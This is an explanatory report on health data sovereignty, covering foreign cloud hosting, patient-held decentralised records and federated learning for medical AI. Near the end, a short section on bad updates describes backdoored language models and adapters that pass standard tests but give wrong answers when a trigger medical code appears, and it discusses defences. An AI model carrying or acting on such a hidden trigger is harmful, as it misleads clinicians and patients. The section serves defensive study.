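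NHS England says Palantir is only a processor, may not use patient data for its own purposes, and must keep the data in the UK. Palantir says it is a software company that does not collect, mine or sell its customers' data.

These replies are relevant to what Palantir might do on its own initiative. They are a weaker answer to the CLOUD Act, because a contract with the NHS can't cancel an American court order, though Britain's data access agreement may give Palantir grounds to challenge one. Ali's argument shows that the US has a power over the company, not that it has used that power on NHS records. The complaint about GP data would still apply if Palantir were British, because it concerns what English health bodies do with one another's records.

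Other critics worry more that the NHS would be unable to change supplier. DAUK (2026), an association of British doctors, asked the government to show how easily the NHS could move the platform's architecture to another supplier, and to publish a transition plan. It also backed a campaign to end the contract at a break clause in February 2027.

The government decided to keep Palantir's NHS contract until 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the health minister, James Frith, called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". A new tender will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. It will emphasise open standards and leave more room for British technology, but foreign companies may bid, and Frith did not say whether Palantir could. An independent review of the platform is due in 2029, which may be too late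 to influence the choice of a replacement.

### Losing the service

Dependence on a foreign supplier is a separate risk from disclosure. A hospital can be in serious trouble if its software stops working, even if none of its records have been disclosed.

Ali cites the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor lost access to a Microsoft email account in 2025 after the US imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, though it acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected. The case is evidence that sanctions can cause an individual to lose a service, but weaker evidence that the US government could cut off a hospital's service. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

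Vilbœuf described a slower failure, in which an American supplier stops sending updates. The French platform would lose security fixes first, so its data would become easier to steal even though it stayed in France.

French ownership does not necessarily solve this. Two French cloud operators, Bleu and S3NS, run technology from Microsoft and Google respectively. Chatelain argued that such companies, though French in ownership and funding, remain exposed if the Americans withdraw. The four arrangements below protect against different things:

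| Who hosts the X-rays in France | What a US order to the host could produce | What happens if US suppliers withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| American company, which holds the keys | Readable scans | The hospital may lose its archive unless it has another copy |
| American company, with keys only at the hospital | Encrypted scans and account details | The hospital may lose its archive unless it has another copy |
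| French company using American software | Probably nothing, if no American company can reach the data | The service continues at first, but updates stop |
| French company using software it can maintain itself | Probably nothing, if the host has no US ties | The service continues, though replacing American chips may be hard |

### Rules against sending data abroad

The United States also restricts where its citizens' data may go. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits transfers of bulk sensitive data to "countries of concern", including China, Russia and Iran, and to people and companies linked to them. "Bulk" means data on more than 10,000 Americans for health records and more than 100 for human genomes.

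The rule bans selling or licensing such data to these buyers. It allows some employment, investment and supplier contracts if the American side meets security requirements, and it exempts some activities, such as certain clinical trials. It applies even to de-identified or encrypted data, so an American hospital that has removed the identifiers from a million X-rays under HIPAA cannot sell them to a developer in Beijing. The hospital can still sell them to a developer in Boston without asking the patients, so the rule gives the government more control over the records but does not give patients any.

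Chinese regulations in force since 2019 bar foreign organisations from collecting or storing Chinese human genetic resources in China, or sending them abroad.

### What domestic hosting costs

Hosting itself may be a fairly small part of the cost. France's platform spent about €10.5 million on Azure between 2019 and February 2026, and roughly as much on consultants. Ghariani said that Scaleway's offer was among the cheapest and expected no substantial difference in running costs, though running two systems during the move will be expensive. Smaller public bodies may find such a move harder. A committee of the French Sénat narrowed a bill on hosting public data partly because of the financial and technical difficulties it could cause some local authorities.

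Delay has probably done France more harm. The dispute over Azure held up the platform's copy of the national database, and Vilbœuf admitted that researchers still waited too long for data. Moving earlier would also have had drawbacks, because French clouds lacked features the platform wanted. Ghariani said better tools for managing access and encryption keys had appeared only since 2023. AI developers also need large numbers of specialised chips, and a country that excludes American clouds has fewer places to rent them. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025.

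Strict hosting rules can also shrink the datasets available for training AI. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 680 patients in France and 4,500 in the EU, so a model trained only on French records would have far fewer examples. The European Health Data Space requires storage in the EU but lets countries make exceptions for some foreign hosts. Ghariani expects France to refuse to share data with countries whose standards are lower than its own, and expects lawsuits about it.

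Finally, domestic hosting makes records easier for the home government to reach. Ali cites an Observer report that Louis Mosley, Palantir's UK head, said the company would go along with using health records for mass deportations if Reform UK came to power with a "clear public mandate" for it. A British supplier using British servers would face the same demand and might be less able to refuse. An immigrant who fears deportation from Britain could reasonably worry more about the British government than about the US government.

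## Can patients keep their own records in decentralised storage?

Patients can keep copies of their medical records in decentralised storage, but so far they have mostly done so in prototypes and small trials. Such storage could appeal to someone who trusts neither a foreign cloud company nor the home government. There are two main designs. In one, each person has a *personal data store* and decides which doctors and apps may read it. In the other, a *peer-to-peer network* of many machines holds encrypted files, and the patient gives keys to chosen readers. Neither design removes the hospital's existing copy.

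### A store for each person

Solid is the best-known system of personal data stores. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, designed it to separate data from applications, as Schneier on Security's *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency* (2025) explains. The article's author works for Inrupt, which Berners-Lee co-founded to sell Solid software. A health app usually keeps its users' data in its own database. With Solid, each user has a store called a *pod*, and apps need the user's permission to read or add to it.

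A patient could put a chest X-ray in a pod, let a lung specialist read it, and let an AI tool read only that file. If the patient later withdraws the AI tool's permission, the pod's server will refuse the tool's next request.

How much control patients have depends on who runs the server. A patient can run one at home, but most people would use a pod that a company or public body hosts. Solid's access rules control who can access the files through the server, but they don't stop the host from reading them. A court could therefore order the host to hand over readable scans, just as it could order a cloud company that holds the encryption keys.

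Pods also add copies of the data. In a webinar covered by Hasselt University's *The role of SOLID technology in healthcare* (2025), the data scientist Jef Hooyberghs described a system that puts another copy in the pod whenever someone uses the data. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) adds that people will have several pods from different organisations, each with its own copies. The patient gains a fuller record and a convenient way to share it, but the hospital keeps the original and can still make a deal with an AI developer without going through the pod.

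### From the scan to the reader

Peer-to-peer designs try to avoid trusting the host at all. Suppose a patient wants to store a 10 MB X-ray on such a network and let a specialist see it. The patient's app goes through these steps:

1. It picks a random *data key* and encrypts the scan with it.
2. It calculates a *hash* of the encrypted file, a short string that would almost certainly be different if even one bit of the file changed. On the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), an address built from such a hash identifies the file. This is called *content addressing*. The specialist can fetch the file from any machine that has it and check that nobody has altered it.
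3. It spreads the encrypted file over several machines, as full copies or as coded pieces.
4. It *wraps* the data key for each reader. The specialist has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt things for the specialist, and a private key, which decrypts them. The app encrypts the data key with the specialist's public key, and again with the patient's own. The large file needs only one round of encryption, however many readers there are.
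5. It logs the permission, often on a *blockchain*, a ledger of which many computers keep identical copies and whose past entries are very hard to change.
6. If the patient changes their mind, it logs a cancellation.

IPFS doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep a file. If every machine storing the file deletes it, its address no longer works. Filecoin, a related network, pays operators to store files for an agreed period and requires them to prove regularly that they still have them.

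### Seven pieces or four copies?

The simplest protection against losing the scan is to put full copies on four machines. This takes 40 MB and survives the loss of any three. *Erasure coding* also survives any three losses but takes less space. The app cuts the 10 MB file into four parts of 2.5 MB each and calculates three extra pieces of the same size. The seven pieces take up 17.5 MB in total, and any four of them are enough to rebuild the file.

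To see why this works, suppose the file is just two numbers, 3 and 5. Plotted at positions 1 and 2 on a graph, they lie on a straight line that reaches 7 at position 3. The app stores each of the three numbers on a different machine. If the 3 is lost, the 5 and the 7 still determine the line, which gives 3 at position 1. With four parts, the app uses a curve that any four of its points determine, and calculates three more points on it. It repeats this for the whole file, using a form of arithmetic that keeps the extra pieces from growing larger than the original parts.

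Both methods survive any three losses, but four copies are safer because a fourth loss is more likely among seven machines than among four. If each machine has a 10% chance of vanishing, independently of the others, the chance of losing all four copies is 0.01%, while the chance of losing at least four of the seven pieces is about 0.27%. Coding the scan into ten pieces instead of seven reduces the chance of losing the scan to roughly 0.001%. That takes 25 MB, so it is both smaller and safer than four copies. IPFS doesn't do this coding itself, so a record system built on it would have to add it.

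### Revocation can't recall a copy

Once the specialist has decrypted the X-ray and saved it, cancelling the permission has no effect on that copy. The same is true of copies saved by an AI developer, who normally needs readable scans for training.

Revocation may not stop the specialist from reading a scan they haven't yet opened. If they already have the wrapped key, they can still fetch the encrypted file from the network, unwrap the data key and read the scan. To prevent this, the patient would have to encrypt the scan with a new key, wrap that key for the remaining readers, and get the machines to delete the old version. If the old version remains, a new key still protects later changes to a list of medications, but it doesn't protect an old X-ray, because both versions contain the same image.

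A pod is better in this respect because its server can deny the records to anyone who hasn't already copied them. However, the patient has to trust whoever runs the server.

### MedRec

Much of the work on blockchains for medical records goes back to MedRec, a 2016 prototype from the MIT Media Lab. In *MedRec*, Azaria, Ekblaw and colleagues described a system in which records stayed in the databases of hospitals and other providers. A private blockchain network ran *smart contracts*, programs stored on the chain, which listed each patient's providers and who else could see which records.

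Each entry contained a database query for part of a record and a hash of the result. When another doctor asked for that part, a program at the hospital checked the doctor's digital signature, looked up the permission on the chain and ran the query. Patients could share single fields and set expiry dates.

MedRec decentralised the permissions but left the records in providers' existing databases, so the hospital could still read and copy everything. Azaria and colleagues acknowledged that each provider had to secure its own database and that the system relied on laws such as HIPAA to limit copying.

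They also proposed that medical researchers help run the blockchain in exchange for anonymised statistics, such as the average iron level in a week's blood tests. In *MedRec*, Lippman, Nchinda and colleagues (2018) described a redesign that dropped this idea and had healthcare providers maintain the chain and vote on new members. They tested it with databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where a new non-profit centre was to continue the work. They also suspected that patients would find managing their own data a chore, like managing a retirement plan, which young and healthy people tend to neglect. On its *MedRec* page, the MIT Digital Currency Initiative describes the system as an open-source prototype and mentions a pilot with Beth Israel Deaconess, but no regular service.

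### A 2025 design and what it costs

*A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (Romel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that goes further than MedRec by taking records out of the hospital's database. The patient's app encrypts each record and stores it on IPFS or Amazon's S3 cloud storage. Each patient has a smart contract on Ethereum, a public blockchain, which holds the records' addresses and hashes, the wrapped (encrypted) keys and the permissions. To grant access, the patient signs a message that specifies the record, the reader, the expiry date and the wrapped key, and includes a one-time number so that nobody can submit the same permission twice.

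The team tested the system on an Ethereum test network with computer-generated patient records. Opening a 1 MB record took on average 1.4 seconds from IPFS and 0.7 seconds from Amazon. Checking and decrypting the file took about 0.03 seconds of that. A 10 MB record took about 3.5 seconds from IPFS and 2.1 from Amazon, which seems fast enough for most clinics.

Fees are a bigger obstacle. At the prices Romel and colleagues assumed, setting up a patient's contract costs around $200 and each permission about $7. A patient with 50 records and three readers for each would pay roughly $2,000 in all. A *layer-2* network, which bundles transactions before recording them on the main chain, would cut the cost of a permission to about $0.54, though fees vary with congestion.

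AI training multiplies these fees. Separate permissions for 800,000 images, roughly the number in Annalise.ai's training set, would cost about $5.6 million on the main chain or about $430,000 on layer 2. For research, the team instead proposes a service that decrypts the records patients have selected, removes identifiers and encrypts the results for a research group. This would be cheaper, but the service could read every record, so patients would again have to trust a central operator.

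The design also has the revocation weakness described above. The contract does not return the record's address to a revoked reader, but the address and the wrapped keys are public. Romel and colleagues acknowledge that this check is for the user's convenience and that only encryption keeps the record secret. A reader whose permission has ended can therefore still decrypt the record as long as the old encrypted file is online. They rate the remaining risk of unauthorised access as "None" in their summary of threats, which is too optimistic.

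### Few real patients so far

Most blockchain record systems have never held a real patient's record. In *Blockchain applications in electronic health records*, Chandak, Chandak and Soni (2026) found 16 empirical studies. Thirteen were prototypes, simulations or architectures, and three were pilots or case studies. None was a production system shared by several institutions.

The review reports that blockchain systems had 44% fewer security incidents than conventional ones. Some of the underlying studies measured this with simulated attacks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed. The review also states at one point that a quarter of the studies went beyond the pilot stage, although its own count shows none that did.

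Shaikh, Memon and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a larger review, *A Systematic Literature Review for Blockchain-Based Healthcare Implementations*. They covered 82 studies, including some on tracing drugs and preventing fraud. Although they looked for practical applications, most of the studies described proofs of concept, and few described systems in everyday clinical use. This has changed little in newer work. In *CITADEL*, for example, Segar and Vijayan (2026) combined a blockchain with AI training, but tested it on 5,000 synthetic patients.

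Solid has reached patients on a small scale. In 2020, ITPro's *Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee launches Solid privacy platform for enterprises* named Britain's NHS as an early adopter. The clearest recent example is in Flanders, Belgium, where five hospitals had begun storing information about patients' visits in pods by November 2024, according to Slashdot's *Belgian Region Trials Web Founder's Data Privacy System*, a summary of a Bloomberg story.

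The hospital use that Hasselt University's report describes was fairly modest. We Are, a health data project led by the Flemish research organisation VITO, first used the pods in production for a survey on the quality of hospital stays. In January 2025 it added a survey for people with TTP, a rare blood disease. Inrupt's *VITO creates Solid-based system for sharing personal health data* also describes questionnaires as the first test case. Storing a questionnaire is much easier than storing decades of scans and notes that doctors must be able to rely on.

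In 2026, van Schyndel, van Noord and colleagues still called We Are a "proposed" model and noted that there was little evidence on whether citizens want such stores. Solid itself remains active. In July 2026, Berners-Lee and a Solid project lead at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, spoke at the EDM Association's webinar *One copy of the truth* (2026).

Google and Microsoft both ran services where patients kept their own records, but Google closed Google Health in 2012 and Microsoft closed HealthVault in 2019. Their failure suggests that many patients won't put much work into maintaining a record, wherever it is stored. Both services were centralised, so their failure isn't evidence against decentralised storage itself.

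### Lost keys and unconscious patients

A patient who forgets a password can normally ask the hospital to reset it. If only the patient has the private key, nobody can reset it, and losing it means losing the records. The usual proposal is *social recovery*. For example, an app could split the key into five shares and give one each to five relatives and friends, any three of whom could restore it together. The method resembles erasure coding, with added randomness so that two shares reveal nothing about the key. But three of these contacts could also restore the key without the patient's knowledge, a serious risk for someone with a controlling family.

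*Empower Healthcare through a Self-Sovereign Identity Infrastructure* (2025) proposes keeping records on patients' own devices, with social recovery for lost phones. It found only one earlier design with a backup mechanism for health data, and only two that accounted for emergencies.

A stolen key is worse than a lost one, because the thief can sign permissions in the patient's name. Romel and colleagues rate this risk as high. They suggest keeping keys on special hardware or requiring more than one key for each permission, both of which make the system harder to use.

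A patient may be unable to give permission in an emergency, so Romel and colleagues' design lets two approved doctors get two hours of access by signing a request together. They can confirm the access with a justification up to 24 hours after it ends. A hospital service that can unwrap the patient's keys supplies the data key. That service could decrypt the records at any time, so the patient cannot fully exclude the hospital.

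*Empower Healthcare through a Self-Sovereign Identity Infrastructure* proposes letting the patient's contacts open the record for the doctor instead. This avoids giving the hospital a permanent key, but it depends on enough contacts answering their phones, even at night. Nash (2024), in *Decentralized Health Intelligence Network (DHIN)*, leaves emergency care out of scope. That design would let AI developers train on patient-held records without collecting them and pay patients for taking part.

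### What the log reveals, and what it can't prove

Even when a scan is encrypted, its log can reveal a good deal about the patient. If a patient's blockchain address grants access to a cancer clinic every three weeks, an observer can guess that the patient is being treated for cancer. Azaria and colleagues recognised this problem in 2016. Romel and colleagues recommend that doctors use a new address for each patient, and mention private layer-2 networks, but concede that complete secrecy would conflict with a log that others can audit. Their log records who received permission to open a file, but it records who opened the file only if that person chooses to add an entry.

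A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone stored it, but not that the file was accurate or complete to begin with. *Health+* (2026), a system in which patients collect and upload their records, assumes that patients don't alter them. Some will, for instance to delete mentions of a drinking problem before applying for insurance, and a model trained on such records would learn from the edited version.

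Hospitals could digitally sign each document when they issue it, so that a doctor or developer could check where it came from and detect any later edits. A signature doesn't reveal whether the patient has left out another document, so doctors would still need to ask. It also doesn't catch the hospital's own mistakes. Chandak and colleagues recommend checking and cleaning data before it reaches the blockchain, because errors there are hard to remove.

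### Europe's rules for blockchains

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The board generally advises against putting personal data on a blockchain. If a blockchain is necessary, the medical record should be stored off-chain, with at most a pointer or a form of proof on the chain.

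Under the guidelines, organisations should also prefer *permissioned* blockchains, where an authority decides who may take part. On a public chain such as Ethereum, anyone can join and copy the ledger, and it may be unclear who the controller is. Computers outside the European Economic Area may also hold copies, and the rules on sending data abroad would then apply. An organisation needs documented reasons for choosing a chain that isn't permissioned, and should consider whether it needs a blockchain at all.

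The European Data Protection Board treats encrypted or hashed personal data as still personal, so the GDPR continues to apply. A plain hash of a short piece of information, such as a date of birth, is particularly weak because an attacker can hash every possible date and look for a match. The board's guidelines therefore call for including a secret key or a long random value in the hash calculation. A patient's blockchain address also counts as personal data if someone can connect it to the patient.

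The board also says that technical impossibility "cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance with GDPR requirements", so a blockchain's design does not excuse its operators from deleting data. If patients have a right to erasure, the system must be able to handle their requests from the start.

Romel and colleagues' design fits these guidelines poorly because it uses a public blockchain and stores wrapped keys and patients' addresses on it. The researchers suggest that the permanent entries could count as legally required audit logs, which the GDPR may exempt from erasure. That would depend on a law requiring such logs, and a patient's preference for a blockchain would not be enough. The 2018 version of MedRec, where known healthcare providers run the chain, comes closer to what the board wants.

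The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the final guidelines differ little from the 2025 draft. It criticised the board for not explaining when encryption or hashing might make data anonymous after *EDPS v SRB*, the ruling on data that only some holders can link to a person. Someone in a storage network whose machine holds one encrypted piece and no key might argue that the piece isn't personal data in their hands, and the guidelines don't settle whether that is correct.

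### Does destroying the key erase the record?

If nobody can decrypt a scan, destroying it may seem unnecessary. Whether this works depends on what else survives.

| What the patient gets rid of | What may remain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own private key | Other readers' keys | Only the patient loses access |
| Every key that could open the scan | The encrypted scan | Nobody can read it unless the encryption fails |
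| The encrypted scan on every machine | The log and its hashes | The scan is gone, but the log may still identify the patient |

Destroying every key is hard because, in Romel and colleagues' design, each reader's wrapped copy of the data key stays in the blockchain's history. The patient would have to persuade every past reader to destroy their private key, and a hospital probably uses its key for other patients too. A safer design would keep the wrapped keys off the chain, where someone can delete them, though a reader might have saved a copy.

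Encryption can also fail later. Segar and Vijayan warn that a powerful enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve methods that many blockchains use, and medical records stay sensitive for decades. Romel and colleagues wrap their data keys with such a method, so someone could save an encrypted scan now and use the wrapped key on the public chain to open it years later. CITADEL reduces this risk by using newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, but these can't protect files already encrypted the old way and shared.

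The EDPB does not treat destroying a key as erasure. It accepts that this makes the data unintelligible, but only until someone breaks the algorithm, and only if the key never leaked. Destroying the key is therefore a useful safeguard for copies that nobody can reach, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on it alone when a patient asks for deletion.

Deleting the off-chain scan is more convincing. Under the guidelines, the data left on the chain must not identify the patient directly, and the controller must delete any other data that could reasonably be used to identify the patient. If the chain holds only a hash made with a secret random value, and the controller deletes both the scan and that value, the hash no longer identifies anyone. A blockchain address that the patient has used at several clinics could still identify them.

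Deletion also requires the machines storing the file to erase what they hold. If the file is stored as four full copies, all four must be erased, whereas erasing any four of the seven coded pieces makes it impossible to rebuild the whole encrypted file. Erasure coding therefore makes deletion somewhat easier. But on an open network such as IPFS, anyone who has fetched the file can keep it and offer it to others, and the patient may never find out who has it. A pod's host, by contrast, can delete the file and its backups and confirm that it has done so.

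None of these methods affects a decrypted copy on a specialist's laptop or in a developer's training set. For those copies, the patient depends on contracts and data protection law, as with a record that never left the hospital. A model already trained on the scan needs a different remedy.

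## How does federated learning train a model without collecting the records?

Federated learning trains a model by sending it to the records. Each *site*, such as a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changed weights. An *aggregator*, usually a server, combines these *model updates* into one shared model. The developer never needs a readable copy of a patient's X-ray, so there is no copy to recall later. However, the hospitals don't necessarily choose what the model is for or get to keep it.

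### One round with three hospitals

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed the method at Google for phones, for example to improve a keyboard's word predictions without uploading what people type. Their algorithm, *federated averaging*, works like this when the sites are hospitals:

1. The aggregator sends the current model to the hospitals.
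2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records, often going over them several times.
3. Each hospital returns its new weights and the number of records it used.
4. The aggregator averages the weights, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of records.
5. The aggregator sends out the averaged model, and the next round begins.

For a single weight *w*, step 4 is

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / n

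where k is the number of hospitals, w₁ is the weight that the first hospital returns, n₁ is its number of records, and n is the total number of records.

Suppose a model weight starts at 0.30, and three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records return 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. The new weight is (1,000 × 0.20 + 3,000 × 0.40 + 6,000 × 0.50) / 10,000 = 0.44. This is higher than the plain average of about 0.37 because the hospital that returned 0.50 has 60% of the records. All three hospitals start the next round from 0.44.

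Each hospital sent two numbers, its new weight and its record count. The X-rays, reports and patients' names stayed on its machines. But a real update contains millions or billions of weights, and someone who sees it can sometimes use it to reconstruct a training image. McMahan and colleagues accepted that sites must still place some trust in the server.

Averaging the participants' models works better when they all start from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of models to read handwritten digits, giving each model a different set of 600 images. When both models started from the same weights, their average had a lower error on the full dataset than either model alone. When they started from different random weights, their average performed badly. Two networks can solve the same task with their weights arranged differently, and averaging those weights may produce a useless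 model.

Training for longer at each site between updates reduces communication. In the Google tests, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than a version in which the sites sent an update after every step.

### Why hospitals pull the model apart

Long local training also has a drawback, because hospitals' records differ. One hospital may treat mostly older patients, while another may have a scanner that makes lungs look brighter, use a different code for pneumonia, or often leave smoking history blank. *Multimodal medical diagnosis*, a review of AI for clinics with few resources, notes that differences in equipment, patients and disease prevalence slow training and make it less stable.

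Local training reduces the error on local records, so the longer a hospital trains, the closer its model gets to the best one for its own patients. The average of these local models may not be the best model for all the hospitals together. Suppose two equally large hospitals have their lowest errors at weights of 0 and 1, but the same deviation from the best weight adds nine times as much error at the second. If both train until they reach their own best weights, the average is 0.5, while the weight with the lowest total error is 0.9.

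One remedy is to penalise each hospital's model for moving away from the shared one. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed a method called FedProx, in which each site minimises

its own error + (μ/2) × (w − shared w)²

μ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose the smallest of the three hospitals starts its second round from w = 0.44, and its own error is ½(w − 0.20)². Without a penalty, training would move w to 0.20, but with μ = 1 it stops halfway, at 0.32. If μ is too large, the hospital's records hardly affect the model.

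FedProx raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average in tests where the sites differed a lot. Part of the gain probably came from letting slow machines return unfinished work, whereas federated averaging usually drops those machines.

Another remedy is to give each hospital a partly local model. All the hospitals might share the layers that detect edges and shapes, while each trains its own final layer and never sends it out. The survey *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) describes several methods of this kind, including pFedMe and FedFomo. pFedMe separates the training of each site's own model from that of the shared model. In FedFomo, each site combines other sites' models according to how well they suit its own goals. However, a small hospital has few records for training its local part, and a hospital that joins later has no local part.

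Neither remedy helps if the sites want different predictions. *Federated learning* (Horst, Loustalot and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from the Swiss, Danish and US medical regulators, gives the example of two agencies that assess reports of faulty medical devices. One may want to predict how badly patients will be harmed, and the other how likely the fault is to happen again. They would have to agree on one target first, or build a model that predicts both.

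### Sending a program to the hospital

In the *Personal Health Train*, a researcher sends hospitals a whole program, which may train a model or just count patients. The program is the train, the hospitals are the stations, and the connections between them are the tracks. The train is often a *container*, a package that includes all the software the program needs. An administrator at the station runs it and inspects the results before they leave. *A study on interoperability between two Personal Health Train infrastructures* describes a version in which the train adds its result at each hospital before moving on to the next.

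A station can even be one person's health record, according to *Federated Networks for Distributed Analysis of Health Data*, so the idea could work with patient-held storage. However, deep learning may currently require a temporary copy of the data in the cloud, according to the same paper. That would bring back the copying the train is meant to avoid.

*Federated learning and Data Lakehouse for healthcare analytics*, about a German–Tunisian project that uses such a system, says data providers retain "full control over their data". That claim is too strong if the hospital can't tell what the visiting program, or train, does. *PASTA-4-PHT* (Welten, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic audit for trains and tests it on five that real studies had used. The audit found up to 35 critical vulnerabilities per train in the container packages. The researchers did not test whether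 an attacker could have exploited these vulnerabilities, but a hospital that runs an unchecked train exposes its systems to them.

### Cutting the model in two

In *split learning*, the hospital holds only the first few layers of a neural network (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018, *Split learning for health*). The hospital runs an X-ray through those layers and sends the output to a server, which runs it through the remaining layers and calculates the error. The server then sends back the gradients of the error with respect to that output, and the hospital uses them to adjust its own layers.

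In the basic version of split learning, the server also needs the correct diagnoses. A U-shaped version avoids this by keeping the last layers in the hospital, so both the X-ray and the diagnosis stay there. Split learning can also combine different kinds of data about the same patients. A radiology centre and a pathology laboratory can each run their own first layers, and the server joins the outputs.

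Split learning leaves the hospital with much less computing to do than federated learning. In a test with 100 sites and ordinary photographs, each site needed about 0.15 trillion calculations, compared with 29.4 trillion for federated learning. Split learning used more data traffic per site than federated learning with 100 sites (6 GB against 3 GB), but less with 500 (1.2 GB against 2.4 GB).

*Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023) found that split learning and federated learning were similarly accurate on five health datasets, and lists better protection of the model as an advantage of split learning. That protection mainly benefits the developer. A hospital that has only some of the layers can't copy the model, but it also can't use the finished model without the server.

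### Doing without a central server

*Swarm learning* is meant to take power away from the aggregator. Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021) argued in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* that ordinary federated learning leaves the model's weights with central custodians, "which concentrates power". In their design, the hospitals elect a member to combine the weights, and this role passes between them. A private blockchain records who may take part, and a smart contract on it admits new members. Patients' records are not stored on the blockchain.

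They tested the design by splitting data, including more than 95,000 chest X-rays, across simulated sites. The swarm's model performed better than those that individual sites trained alone.

A swarm can train a model without a permanent server and still depend on a central organisation, because someone has to choose the disease, write the training code and set the rules for joining. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between a server that combines the weights and an organisation that tells the participants what to do.

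The software can also come from a single supplier. For example, *SwarmMAP*, in which three peers trained a model to identify cell types, used a Hewlett Packard Enterprise system that included a component for managing the company's licences. Several of the company's employees co-wrote the original swarm learning paper.

### Fine-tuning a language model with small adapters

Large language models are difficult to train with federated learning because hospitals would have to send billions of weights in every round. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, avoids this by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small *adapter* that modifies their effect.

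A layer of such a model may contain a matrix, or grid of weights, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 16.8 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to this matrix as the product of two thin matrices, for example one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Together they have only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. This restricts how the model can change, but the changes it allows are often enough for a narrow task.

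*Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used adapters to train models to find diagnoses, drugs and tests in clinical notes. With Llama 3.1, an openly downloadable model from Meta, each site sent about 42 million numbers instead of 8 billion, which cut each transfer from roughly 30 GB to 0.16 GB. The training fitted on a single consumer graphics card.

Existing datasets represented the hospitals. On notes from MIMIC-III, an American intensive care dataset, the best federated method scored 0.850 out of 1 with two sites and 0.803 when a third joined. The score for training on pooled data also fell, from 0.856 to 0.840. Differences between the notes therefore explain part of the drop, and federated training seems to have made it larger. MIMIC-III has much longer notes than the other datasets and mentions nearly twice as many drugs as the third site's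 notes.

Averaging the two matrices in each adapter separately also gives a different result from averaging the changes they represent. Suppose one hospital's two matrices are the numbers 1 and 1, and another's are 3 and 3. The changes they represent are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9, which average 5. If the aggregator averages the matrices first, it gets 2 and 2, which represent a change of 2 × 2 = 4.

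Cao, Li and colleagues showed in *Pub2FedIE* (November 2026) how to reduce the training that hospitals have to do. They first trained an adapter on public biomedical texts, then sent it to three simulated hospitals. When each hospital trained for only 30 steps, starting from this adapter improved the average score for finding medical terms by 15 to 19 points out of 100, depending on the language model. After 480 steps, the advantage was about one point.

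After 30 steps, the averaged adapter scored about four points higher than the adapters the hospitals had trained alone. After 120 steps, averaging made almost no difference with one language model and slightly lowered the score with the other. The effect also varied between sites. In one comparison after 60 steps, averaging raised the score on MIMIC-III by 11 points but lowered another site's by 1.5. A hospital that can do plenty of training itself may therefore gain little from joining.

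### When a hospital sends a bad update

The aggregator can't see the records, so it can't easily tell whether an update is correct. McMahan and colleagues left corrupted updates out of their study. In the example with three hospitals, suppose the smallest misplaces a decimal point and returns 20 instead of 0.20. The new weight becomes 2.42 instead of 0.44. A hospital can also distort the average by exaggerating its size. If the smallest returned 0.20 but claimed 91,000 records, the new weight would be about 0.22.

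A deliberate attack can be harder to notice. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* of models with *backdoors*. These models do well on standard tests but give wrong answers when a particular medical code or description of symptoms appears. Attackers can also hide backdoors in adapters.

The aggregator can limit how far any one hospital moves a weight, or use the median instead of the average. The median of 20, 0.40 and 0.50 is 0.50, so the misplaced decimal point does little harm. The aggregator can also discard updates that differ greatly from the rest, and test each new model on records it trusts. Hospitals can check their own data for suspicious entries before training.

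These defences can hurt honest hospitals. A children's hospital may send unusual updates because its patients differ from those at other hospitals, and an aggregator that discards them will produce a worse model for children. *Secure aggregation*, which hides individual updates from the aggregator to protect patients, also makes bad updates harder to find.

### Who controls the finished model?

| Method | What leaves the hospital | Who coordinates | Who has the finished model |
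|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Weights and a record count | A central server | The server's operator, and usually the hospitals |
| Personal Health Train | Results, which may include a trained model | The operator of the tracks | The researcher who sent the train |
| Split learning | Outputs of the hospital's layers, and diagnoses in the basic version | A central server | The hospital and the server's operator each have a part |
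| Swarm learning | Weights | Elected members, under agreed rules | Every member |
| Federated fine-tuning | Adapter weights | Usually a central server | Anyone with both the adapter and the original model |

*Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* argues that federated learning can give power back to poorer countries, because "the algorithm moves South" and the data stays where it is. This is right about the records, since a hospital that keeps them can refuse the next project, which it can't do once a foreign company has a copy.

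But the model may be worth more to a company than the records. If the company chooses the task, writes the code and keeps the final weights, it can sell the product without ever holding an X-ray. If I-MED had used federated learning, Annalise.ai would not have needed copies of I-MED's scans, but it could still have built the same product, and the patients would have had no more say.

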